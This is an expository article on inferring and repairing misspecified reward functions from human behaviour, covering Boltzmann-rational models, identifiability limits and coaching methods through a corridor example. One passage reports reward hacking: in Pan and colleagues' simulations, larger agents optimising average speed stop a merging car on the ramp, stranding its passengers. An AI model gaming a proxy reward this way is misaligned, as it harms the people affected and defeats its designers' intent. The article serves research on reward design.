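# Inferring and repairing a human's misspecified reward function from suboptimal behaviour

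## What it means for a reward function to be missing something or wrong

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward function assigns a number to each state or step. People write reward functions for machines or convey them by example, and researchers also model people as acting on reward functions. In each case, the function can leave something out or weigh it wrongly. The error often first appears as behaviour that looks bad, such as a self-driving car stopping on the on-ramp or a person settling for the smaller of two prizes. Work on inferring and repairing misspecified rewards tries to identify the faulty part of the reward function from this behaviour and then correct it.

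### States, actions and return

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations that can occur), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, and a rule for where things start. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each state. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the return of a trajectory is its total reward, often with later rewards counting for less:

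$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_{t+1}$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example in which a safe drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The reward function is wrong for them, because a crash would have to return less than −90 to match their preference.

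A gridworld, in which an agent moves one cell at a time, is a still simpler example. A person stands in a corridor. A cell two steps to the left gives a reward of +10, and a cell six steps to the right gives +100. No other cell gives a reward, and the walk ends when the person reaches either one. The person walks left. (*Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, 2019) puts the same two rewards in the top corners of a small board.) Without discounting, walking left returns 10 and walking right would have returned 100. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the returns are 9 and about 59. Walking left is better only if γ is below about 0.56, which would mean the person discounts future rewards very steeply.

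### Linear rewards

Many methods for inferring rewards work with a linear reward function. Someone lists features, which are measured aspects of behaviour such as the distance to a person or the tilt of a cup, and each feature gets a weight:

$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s)$$

Without discounting, a trajectory's return is then the dot product of the weights and the features summed over its steps. In the corridor, two features are enough: "has just reached the left prize" and "has just reached the right prize", with weights 10 and 100.

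A reward that is linear in its features can still capture nonlinear preferences, because the features themselves can be nonlinear. For example, if a person minds a robot only when it comes within half a metre, the reward can use a feature that is 1 inside that distance and 0 outside it. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, defend linearity partly for this reason and partly because it keeps the computation feasible and the result readable. They also point out that only the direction of the weight vector matters, since multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged. A linear reward can therefore be wrong in its list of features or in the ratios between its weights, but not in its overall scale.

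### When a wrong number does harm

A reward function can differ from the true one in nearly every number and still produce the right behaviour. For this reason Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, define misspecification by its consequences. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy π under the true reward r, and $\pi^*_{\hat r}$ for the best policy under some candidate reward $\hat r$. The candidate is misspecified if

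$$J_r(\pi^*_{\hat r}) < J_r(\pi^*_r)$$

A candidate reward function is misspecified if an agent that optimizes it earns less true reward than it could have. A walker who believes that the right-hand cell gives no reward goes left and earns 10 instead of 100. A walker who believes that it gives 20 still goes right and earns the full 100, even though the estimate is off by a factor of five.

Some changes to a reward function leave the best policy the same in every environment. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this is true of multiplying the reward by a positive factor, and of adding to each step the change in some "potential" assigned to the states. In the corridor, suppose a cell's potential is minus its distance from the +100 prize, except that both prizes have potential zero. Adding the change in potential at every step gives either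 walk exactly 6 more points, so the totals become 16 and 106, and going right is still better by 90. Any other kind of change can make the best policy worse unless one knows more about the environment.

That last condition matters in practice. Suppose the way right is now icy, so that only three attempts in ten arrive and the rest earn nothing. Going right is truly worth 30, but the walker who believes in a prize of 20 values it at 6, less than the 10 on the left. The walker's beliefs have not changed, but they are now misspecified. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) extended the 1999 result to a full catalogue of harmless changes. They also proved that if rewards may depend on the state that an action leads to, a learned reward can fit the training environment perfectly and still be practically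 arbitrary wherever a new environment's transitions differ.

A wrong reward function does not always do harm. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tests nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulations (traffic, Covid policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid), using agents of increasing size. True reward fell in five cases and held up in four. In one of the five, the flawed reward was the cars' average speed, while the true aim was short commutes. Small networks let the merging car join the highway, but large ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept the more numerous highway cars moving fast and left the passengers on the ramp stuck. One of the four harmless rewards penalised shooting in Riverraid, although the true reward was the game score. Larger agents shot less, survived longer and picked up points at the checkpoints.

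The four harmless cases may not all be harmless. One is a Riverraid reward that penalised jerky movement too little, and when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on such a reward for longer, the agent's true reward eventually dropped. The definition above concerns the best policy for the candidate reward, which a weak agent may never find.

Some errors in a reward function can also speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved this in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* for a simplified setting with policy gradient, the standard way of training language models on rewards. An agent can get stuck on a mediocre outcome that it already produces often, and a reward that wrongly scores that outcome low steers the agent away from it. In the corridor, this would mean changing the nearby +10 to zero. The definition by best policy is therefore right for asking what a reward function ultimately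 favours, but it leaves out how the reward affects learning, which is Muslimani and colleagues' objection to judging rewards by their best policies alone.

### Missing, misweighted and imagined components

Three different errors in the walker's idea of the reward lead to the same walk left:

| The walker's idea of the reward | Expected from left | Expected from right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing component: does not know of the +100 | 10 | 0 |
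| Wrong weight: thinks that the right prize is 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Imagined component: knows both prizes, but believes in a toll of 95 on the way right | 10 | 5 |

A linear reward function is a weighted sum of features. It is missing a component if a feature that affects the true reward has zero weight or isn't in the feature list. A weight is wrong if its ratio to the other weights differs from the ratio in the true reward. A component is imagined if it has a nonzero weight but doesn't affect the true reward.

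Missing and imagined rewards need different repairs. Telling the third walker about the +100 achieves nothing, because that walker already knows about it. This is a gap in existing methods, since Tabrez and colleagues infer only missing rewards and say that they leave out imagined ones. A reward function can also have both errors at once. The traffic reward above uses average speed in place of commute time, so it has one missing component and one imagined component.

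### Who knows the true reward

What counts as evidence, and what needs repair, depends on who has the true reward to begin with.

Sometimes the machine has the complete reward function and the person does not. The true reward is then the one the task actually gives, and all of it is programmed into the machine. Tabrez and colleagues give the example of an operator in a search-and-rescue mission who sends a drone on a route beyond its range. The machine uses the operator's actions as evidence of what they misunderstand, and repairs their understanding by telling them what they are missing. This assumes that the bad plan comes from a bad reward function, although poor planning or false beliefs about the world could produce the same plan.

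In other cases the person knows well enough what they want, but has written a proxy reward that does not capture it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants her robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it, and the robot drives straight in. Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence of what she wants, interpreted in light of the environment she wrote it for. Later work by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also uses people's judgements of behaviour. They write the true reward as the proxy plus a correction, $r = \hat r_{\text{proxy}} + g$, and learn $g$ from preference comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two trajectories. They argue that a proxy can produce terrible behaviour and still need changes on only a few transitions.

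A person may also know what they want but convey only part of it when teaching. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching a robot arm to carry a coffee cup. The teacher concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. Afterwards the robot keeps the cup upright but goes uncomfortably close to the laptop. Distance to the laptop is an underspecified feature, meaning that it matters to the teacher but the teaching contains little information about it. The evidence is the demonstrations, including how much each feature varies across them, and the repair changes the learner's estimate of the weights. A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), sorts features into well taught, underspecified and irrelevant, and uses preference comparisons to fill in the underspecified ones.

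Confusing these situations can make a repair harmful. If the corridor is a game that awards points, a robot that sees someone walk left should mention the +100 on the right. If the numbers are only the robot's guess at what the person enjoys, the same walk is evidence that the guess is wrong. A robot that then lectures the person about the prize on the right is trying to correct the only one who knows what the person enjoys.

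### Learning from people who make mistakes

To draw conclusions about a reward from behaviour, one needs a model of how reward turns into behaviour. People slip, so the model has to allow for some bad choices under a perfectly good reward. The common choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of an option c from a set C grows exponentially with its return:

$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, G(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, G(c'))}$$

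The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero they choose at random, and as β approaches infinity they always choose the best. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that this formula can model different kinds of human input. A demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have shown. A written proxy is a choice among all the reward functions the designer could have written, each judged by the behaviour it leads to.

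The walker can go left (reward 10), go right (reward 100) or stand still (reward 0). At β = 0.01, a walker who knows the true reward goes left 23% of the time, goes right 56% and stands still 21%. At β = 0.05, the same walker goes right 98% of the time and left 1%.

The same model can be used to infer the walker's reward from its behaviour. We assume beforehand that the walker is equally likely to know the full reward or to be missing the +100. Without the +100, the probability of walking left is 36% at β = 0.01 and 45% at β = 0.05. After one walk left, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the +100 is missing at 61% in the first case and 98% in the second. The same evidence therefore supports either a weak hunch or near certainty, depending on how careful we assume the walker is.

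The choices alone don't determine β, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward function, and that the commonly used model effectively sets β to 1.

For preference comparisons there are only two options, and the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model:

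$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,[G(A) - G(B)])}$$

People make more mistakes when the options have similar rewards. In the car example, the safe drive and the parked car differ in reward by 10, so a person choosing between them picks the safe drive 73% of the time at β = 0.1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 0.5. The parked car and the crash differ by 50, so a person picks the parked car more than 99% of the time even at β = 0.1.

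This noise is useful because the rate of mistakes reveals how much better one trajectory is than another, whereas perfectly consistent answers would reveal only which is better. Skalse and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, noisy comparisons of this kind leave less ambiguity about the reward than noiseless ones. But this depends on people making mistakes at exactly the rates this curve predicts, and there is little reason to expect that they do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that accurate inference of human values needs richer models of bounded rationality. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a more modest fix, which lets β vary and gives less weight to the comparisons that bias has probably distorted.

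Merker and colleagues instead give each feature its own coefficient, so that the probability of a demonstration is proportional to $\exp(\sum_i \beta_i w_i \phi_i(\tau))$. The model can then represent a teacher who is careful about the cup but careless about the laptop. The laptop problem is hard because the formula contains only the product $\beta_i w_i$. A teacher who cares a lot about the laptop but ignores it (weight 5, coefficient 0) produces the same demonstrations as one who attends to it but does not care about it (weight 0, coefficient 1), and more demonstrations of the same kind will not distinguish the two.

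## Telling a wrong reward from poor planning or false beliefs

The laptop problem is one case of a wider difficulty. An observer sees only a person's behaviour, which depends on what they want, what they believe about the world and how they plan. The walker who takes the +10 on the left may not know about the +100 on the right, but at least two other explanations fit the walk just as well.

A walker who knows about both prizes may still go left out of impatience or because of a false belief. If the discount factor γ is below about 0.56, the walker prefers the left prize because 10γ exceeds 100γ⁵. Alternatively, the walker would gladly wait for the larger prize but thinks a wall blocks the way right.

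These explanations call for different repairs. A walker who has never heard of the +100 needs to be told about it. One who believes in the wall already knows about the +100 but needs to be told that the way is open. The impatient walker knows both facts, so information won't help. If impatience is part of what this person wants, nothing needs repair. If it is a lapse they will regret, giving them part of the 100 along the way might help. A coaching system that assumes a rational person, like that of Tabrez and colleagues, can explain the behaviour only by a reward function that lacks the +100.

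Considering more explanations also makes a single walk left weaker evidence of a missing prize. When the only candidates were a fully informed walker and one who was missing the +100, one walk left made the missing prize 98% likely at β = 0.05. If we add an impatient walker with γ = 0.5 and one who believes in the wall, and start with all four equally likely, that probability falls to 35%. The chance of walking left is 1% for the informed and patient walker, 45% for the one who is missing the prize, 45% for the one who believes in the wall and 37% for the impatient one. More walks in the same corridor would slowly distinguish the impatient walker from the others, but they would never distinguish the missing prize from the imagined wall, because both explanations predict exactly the same choices.

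### Many planners, many rewards, one policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function R together with a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The observer knows the person's whole policy π, meaning what they would do in every state, and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner outputs π whatever the reward is.

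Here are four pairs that fit the walk left, if standing still always pays 0:

| Planner | Reward on the left | Reward on the right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully rational: picks the highest return | +10 | 0 |
| Fully anti-rational: picks the lowest return | −10 | 0 |
| Indifferent: goes left whatever the reward | 0 | 0 |
| Impatient: discounts with γ = 0.5 | +10 | +100 |

The anti-rational walker hates the left prize but walks towards it, just as a rational walker who likes the prize would. The same reversal works for any planner p and reward R. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so if the pair (p, R) fits the behaviour, (−p, −R) fits it too.

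Different rewards can also lead a perfectly rational agent to the same behaviour, but an observer can often learn more about that agent's reward by watching it in other environments. This may not work when the person's planner is unknown, because the indifferent and anti-rational planners can fit the behaviour in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever a robot does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the robot's choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. If each prize could be worth anything from −1 to 1, a robot that flips a coin between them could lose 1 on average compared with picking the better prize, while the worst mistake loses 2.

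### Why preferring simple explanations does not settle it

Theorems like this one are called no-free-lunch results, and the usual way around them is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Running p on R produces π, so a program for any pair that fits is already almost a program for π. A few more lines turn a program for π into a degenerate pair, such as the indifferent planner with a reward of zero. Another is a greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. For every pair that fits, therefore,

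$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(p, R) + c$$

where c is the length of those few lines. A sensible account of the person can be simpler than the degenerate ones by at most c. The reversed pair is also only a few lines longer than the original, so simplicity cannot even tell what a person wants from its exact opposite.

They also conjecture that any sensible account is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to quantify people's biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account would have to give the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, while the degenerate pairs include no such details. Penalising slow programs does not solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex does not solve it either,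 because one can use a degenerate planner in some states and a degenerate reward in the others. The argument does assume a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one the sensible account could be the shortest program.

So behaviour alone is not enough to identify the reward, even with unlimited data and a preference for simplicity. But people work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation, which they call normative assumptions. One is that people rarely work against their own wishes, which rules out the anti-rational walker. Another is that a person plans in the same way from task to task, which lets observers study the planner on tasks with a known reward and apply what they learn to other tasks. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends this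 idea by training a model on such tasks to infer the reward directly from behaviour, without an explicit planner.

Another option is to look inside the planner. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a full house at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her hand is probably better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his confident manner that his hand is better. These two rewards are exact opposites, but both fit the call because each is paired with a different belief. Someone who could see whether Alice was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner would know which she wanted.

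### Inferring false beliefs about how the world works

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a method for people who want sensible things but misjudge what their actions will do. Their model person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a)$$

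T gives the probability of each next state s′. Standard inverse reinforcement learning sets T to the real dynamics and looks for the R that makes the observed actions most likely. Reddy and colleagues instead use T to represent the person's beliefs about the dynamics. They first watch the person do tasks with known rewards and look for the T that best explains the actions. Then they hold that T fixed and infer the reward on new tasks. In principle the method could learn T without known rewards, but they found that this is usually too hard in practice, as the no-free-lunch result suggests.

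Even when the rewards are known, training on a single task can lead the method to the absurd conclusion that the person believes every action leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues use two remedies. One is to collect demonstrations on several tasks, so that a single T has to explain them all. The other is to assume that people expect only outcomes that some available action could really produce. Someone who presses the wrong button is then assumed to have thought it did what another button does.

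In simulated gridworlds, the demonstrators acted on false beliefs about the dynamics. Inverse reinforcement learning recovered accurate rewards when it used T, the model of those beliefs learned from behaviour, and failed when it assumed that the demonstrators knew the real dynamics. Twelve people also played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. The learned T explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. An assistant could then work out where a player was trying to go and choose the action that would take them there under the real physics.

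The method assumes that a person's beliefs stay the same, which suits an experienced operator better than a beginner. It also can only explain systematic errors through T. If a player lands badly because of slow reactions, this may appear in the fitted T as a false belief about gravity.

Later work treats beliefs and goals together. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes how to infer a person's goal g and their beliefs at the same time. Each combination of goal, beliefs and real states starts with a prior probability, and for every action a that the person takes, the observer multiplies it by

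$$P(a \mid b, g) \times P(s' \mid s, a) \times P(b' \mid s')$$

where b and s are the belief and the real state before the action, and b′ and s′ are those after it. The action depends on what the person believes, and the real state affects it only through those beliefs. The difficult term is P(b′ | s′), which says how beliefs arise from the world. That paper avoids it by assuming that the agent knows its environment perfectly, which would rule out the imagined wall from the start.

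*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers feedback from people with false beliefs. In its example, a person evaluating pieces of code overlooks a security vulnerability in one of them. Such feedback can leave several return functions possible, but if the learner knows how the person forms beliefs, the feedback still identifies the correct one in some cases. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related approach for people who pay limited attention. It uses their choices to recover both the reward and how much they dislike gathering information.

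### When a known bias helps, and what a wrong guess costs

Biases do not always make rewards harder to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied this in *Human irrationality* using simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward well enough to check the inferred one against it. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines a state's value as the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. They changed one part of the equation at a time to simulate people who choose noisily, misjudge probabilities, fear losses too much, care only about the best moment or look only a few steps ahead.

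They first used 20 small random environments with 64 candidate reward functions. A robot watched up to 30 steps of behaviour, knew exactly which bias the person had and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. For every bias except the one modelled on loss aversion, there was some strength at which the robot learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person. This comparison takes each bias at its most helpful strength, so it does not mean that the average biased person is easier to learn from. The labels can also mislead, since the most helpful setting for "illusion of control" describes people who think they have less control than they do.

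The corridor shows why a bias can help with inferring the reward. A patient walker goes right whether the left prize is worth 10 or nothing, so an observer can't tell from the walk which it is. A walker with γ = 0.5 goes left if that prize is worth 10 and right if it is worth nothing. Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in a gridworld, where the rational agent always made a detour to the larger reward and the short-sighted one took the smaller reward whenever there was one.

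Planning fewer steps ahead also made a driver's reward easier to infer in a simulation with four candidate rewards, in which a car merges between two others. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four rewards, so the robot typically gave the true reward a probability of 25%, no better than guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead overtook by going off the road if they cared enough about speed, and the probability of the true reward rose to about 50%. For drivers who planned five steps ahead, it was 44%.

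All of this requires the robot to know the human's bias. Chan and colleagues found that a robot that assumes everyone is Boltzmann-rational can draw conclusions that are worse than making no inference at all. The same thing can happen in the corridor. Suppose an impatient walker knows about both prizes, but the robot assumes a patient, Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 0.05. After seeing the walker go left once, the robot is wrongly 98% sure that the walker has never heard of the +100.

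A roughly right model was often good enough to avoid this. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still worked better than assuming Boltzmann-rationality. Even modelling a short planning horizon as steep discounting, or the reverse, worked better. An observer who knows that the walker is impatient may therefore not need to know whether γ is 0.4 or 0.5. But Chan and colleagues point out that benefiting from a bias requires a precise model. They also note that Shah and colleagues' earlier attempt to learn people's biases from data improved very little on the Boltzmann assumption.

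More recent work models planning in more detail. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) draws on the theory that people plan with a simplified picture of the world that leaves out whatever does not seem worth their attention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) lets the planning horizon vary with the state, whereas Chan and colleagues gave each simulated person one fixed horizon.

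### How accurate the model of the person has to be

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a discouraging answer and an encouraging one. They measure model error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one, which is zero when the two are the same. They measure reward error by the squared distance between the true reward parameters θ* and the inferred ones.

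Unfortunately, when actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal, even a tiny error in the assumed model of the person can lead the learner to infer a badly wrong reward. A theorem shows that for any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person who differs from the model by as little as one likes in every state and for whom the demonstrated actions are the most likely ones. The squared error in the reward inferred for that person is more than half the largest possible.

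In a simple example of the construction, a person chooses one number between 0 and 1. Their reward favours actions near 0, but they greatly overvalue actions in an interval right next to 1. The interval is so small that their overall policy is almost the same as the model's. If the only action in the data falls inside it, the learner infers that the person likes actions near 1. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's error has to occur exactly where the data are.

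The encouraging answer needs an extra condition, called strong log-concavity. With a single reward parameter, it says that if one plots the log-probability of any action against the parameter, the curve bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, an action that has lost appeal as the parameter rises cannot become appealing again as it rises further. Under this condition,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

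where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred parameter, π* the person's real policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error. The condition can fail in quite ordinary settings. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three gridworld in which going up is best for low and high values of the parameter but not for those in between.

They also bound the divergence itself when the person has a wrong idea of the dynamics or an unexpected discount factor. These bounds are linear too, but very loose. For a discount error, the bound is

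$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. One of their own gridworlds has five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. If the person's real discount factor were 0.97, the formula would allow a divergence of 500. The reward parameter there lies between 1 and 4, so its squared error cannot exceed 9 in any case, and the guarantee says something new only if c is above about 110.

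The experiments are therefore better evidence than the bounds. In three gridworlds and three versions of Lunar Lander, Hong and colleagues gradually increased a simulated bias, such as underestimating the chance of slipping or the thrust needed to move sideways. Small divergences came with small errors in the inferred reward in every environment. They then collected Lunar Lander games from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. A policy trained to imitate all 10 served as the "true" human. As the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards this policy, the error in the inferred position of the landing pad shrank without sudden jumps.

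This result is encouraging for simple cases, but the test was easy. The unknown reward was a single number, the 10 players' different mistakes were averaged into one policy, and the assumed model improved in a straight line towards the correct one.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) looked for guarantees that hold for every possible reward function. They examined three models of the person. The first assumes that the person always acts optimally, the second that they are Boltzmann-rational, and the third, maximum causal entropy, that they maximise reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. For each model, they asked how a real person can differ from it while the inferred reward still has the same best policies as the true one, or still ranks all policies in the same order.

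| Assumed model | Tolerated if only the best policies must be right | Tolerated if the whole ranking must be right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always optimal | Nothing | Nothing |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any person who sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on the randomness bonus |

This is an argument for using the Boltzmann model rather than assuming perfect rationality. People's mistakes don't have to follow the exponential formula, as long as the best action remains the most common one in every state. But the walkers who go left because they are impatient or imagine a wall break this condition, since their most common action is not the best one in an open corridor without discounting.

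None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the difference between two rewards on a scale where 0 means they rank policies the same way, 1 means they rank them in the opposite order, and 0.5 means their rankings are roughly unrelated. It shows that the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one, however small the error in the discount factor. The same holds for an error in the dynamics, even if it affects only one action in one state. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would still give nearly the right ranking of policies.

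The corridor illustrates the proof. Suppose we add a reward of −4,500 for entering the cell just right of the start and a reward of 5,000 for leaving it. With γ = 0.9, the second reward is worth 0.9 × 5,000 = 4,500 at the moment of entering, so the two cancel and the walker goes right as before. With γ = 0.89, they leave a net loss of 50. Going right is then worth about 56 − 50 = 6, less than the 8.9 for going left, so the walker goes left. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 cannot tell the modified reward function from the original, even though a walker with γ = 0.89 would go left under the modified one and right under the original.

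Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring reward error by the distance between parameters. A tiny reward for going left and an equally tiny penalty for it are very close by that measure, but they lead to opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true of real data, and leave it unclear how often log-concavity holds.

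These objections are fair, but the two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate ask whether there is any reward for which the inference goes badly wrong. The reward with the 4,500 toll is a typical example, and it doesn't describe anything a walker would plausibly want. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the candidate rewards may remove such cases. For example, if only one transition in the environment can carry a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. Hong and colleagues' experiments are probably the better guide when the candidates are a short list of plausible missing or misweighted components, but the worst case deserves more weight when the reward model is a large neural network that can represent almost any reward.

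### Observations that separate the explanations

We cannot tell from more walks in the same corridor whether a walker went left because the prize is missing from their reward or because they imagine a wall, but we can tell by changing the situation slightly. The table shows how each walker who went left would most likely respond.

| Why the walker went left | The +100 moves to two steps right | The walker sees that the way right is open | Someone asks what lies on the right |
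| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing prize | Still goes left | Still goes left | Nothing |
| Impatience (γ = 0.5) | Goes right | Still goes left | A prize, but too far away |
| Imagined wall | Still goes left | Goes right | A prize behind a wall |

Moving the prize changes the environment. At β = 0.05, it raises the impatient walker's chance of going right from 34% to 84%, and it doesn't change the other two walkers' chances as long as nobody tells them about the prize or the open way. Showing a walker the open way sets a belief to a known value, and the walker who believed in the wall then goes right 98% of the time. An observer who would rather not reveal anything can follow Reddy and colleagues and set a task with a known reward, such as fetching a cup from the next cell on the right. A walker who declines the task as impossible probably believes in the wall.

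Merker and colleagues use a similar idea for the teacher who neglected the laptop. Their robot asks for new demonstrations that concentrate on the neglected feature. Merker and colleagues then fit one reward function to the old and new demonstrations, but with separate rationality coefficients for the two sets, because pooling them would assume that the teacher paid the same attention both times. Since the teacher's attention changes between the sets while their wishes stay the same, the data can help to separate the effects of attention from those of wishes.

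Asking the person directly is the easiest test, and in the corridor it separates all three explanations at once. Answers are most reliable on questions of fact, such as whether there is a prize on the right or a wall in the way, and less reliable on questions about values and rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their values, and some people changed their minds about the rational choice after hearing an argument. A walker can therefore say fairly reliably that the prize is too far away, but may give different answers on different days about whether that impatience is a mistake.

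## Finding what a person does not know about the task and telling them

A robot working alongside someone can't stop to ask a question before every move. With Reward Augmentation and Repair through Explanation (RARE), which Tabrez and colleagues introduced in 2019, the robot instead infers from the person's behaviour which part of the reward they seem not to know about, and tells them. The method assumes that people plan well given what they know and that the robot has the complete true reward.

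### Working out which component is missing

The designers split the true reward into n components, which in the corridor are the +10 and +100 prizes. A person may know about any subset of them, so there are 2ⁿ candidate reward functions. The corridor has four: both prizes, only the left one, only the right one, or neither. The robot trains a policy for each candidate, uses it to predict what a person with that reward function would do, and compares the predictions with the person's actual moves.

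Suppose the left prize is three steps away and everyone knows about it, which leaves two candidates. A walker who has never heard of the +100 takes each step left with probability 0.9, and one who knows about it does so with probability 0.1. Few people are unaware of the prize, so the robot starts out only 10% sure that this walker is. After three steps to the left, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{unaware} \mid \text{three steps left}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9^3}{0.1 \times 0.9^3 + 0.9 \times 0.1^3} \approx 0.99$$

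The first step raises the probability only to 50%, because the walker was initially nine times as likely to know about the prize as not to know. The second step raises it to 90%.

Tabrez and colleagues use a different formula at this point. They apply a softmax to the probability of the person's trajectory τ under each candidate reward function $o_i$:

$$P(o_i \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(P(\tau \mid o_i)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(P(\tau \mid o_j)\big)}$$

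The scores are proportional to the exponential of the behaviour's likelihood, although the 2019 paper describes them as proportional to the likelihood itself. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its exponential lies between 1 and about 2.72. With two candidates, no score can exceed 2.72/3.72, or about 0.73, even if the moves are certain under one candidate and impossible under the other. With eight candidates, the ceiling is 0.28. These ceilings follow from the paper's formula, and the figures below apply it to the walk left, but neither appear in the paper.

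| Steps left | Bayes' rule, starting from 0.1 | Softmax of the raw likelihoods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 20 (in a longer corridor) | Almost 1 | 0.53 |

More evidence pushes the softmax scores closer together. Each extra step makes the exact trajectory less probable, even under the correct candidate, so all the likelihoods approach 0 and their exponentials approach 1. With two candidates, each score approaches one half as the trajectory gets longer.

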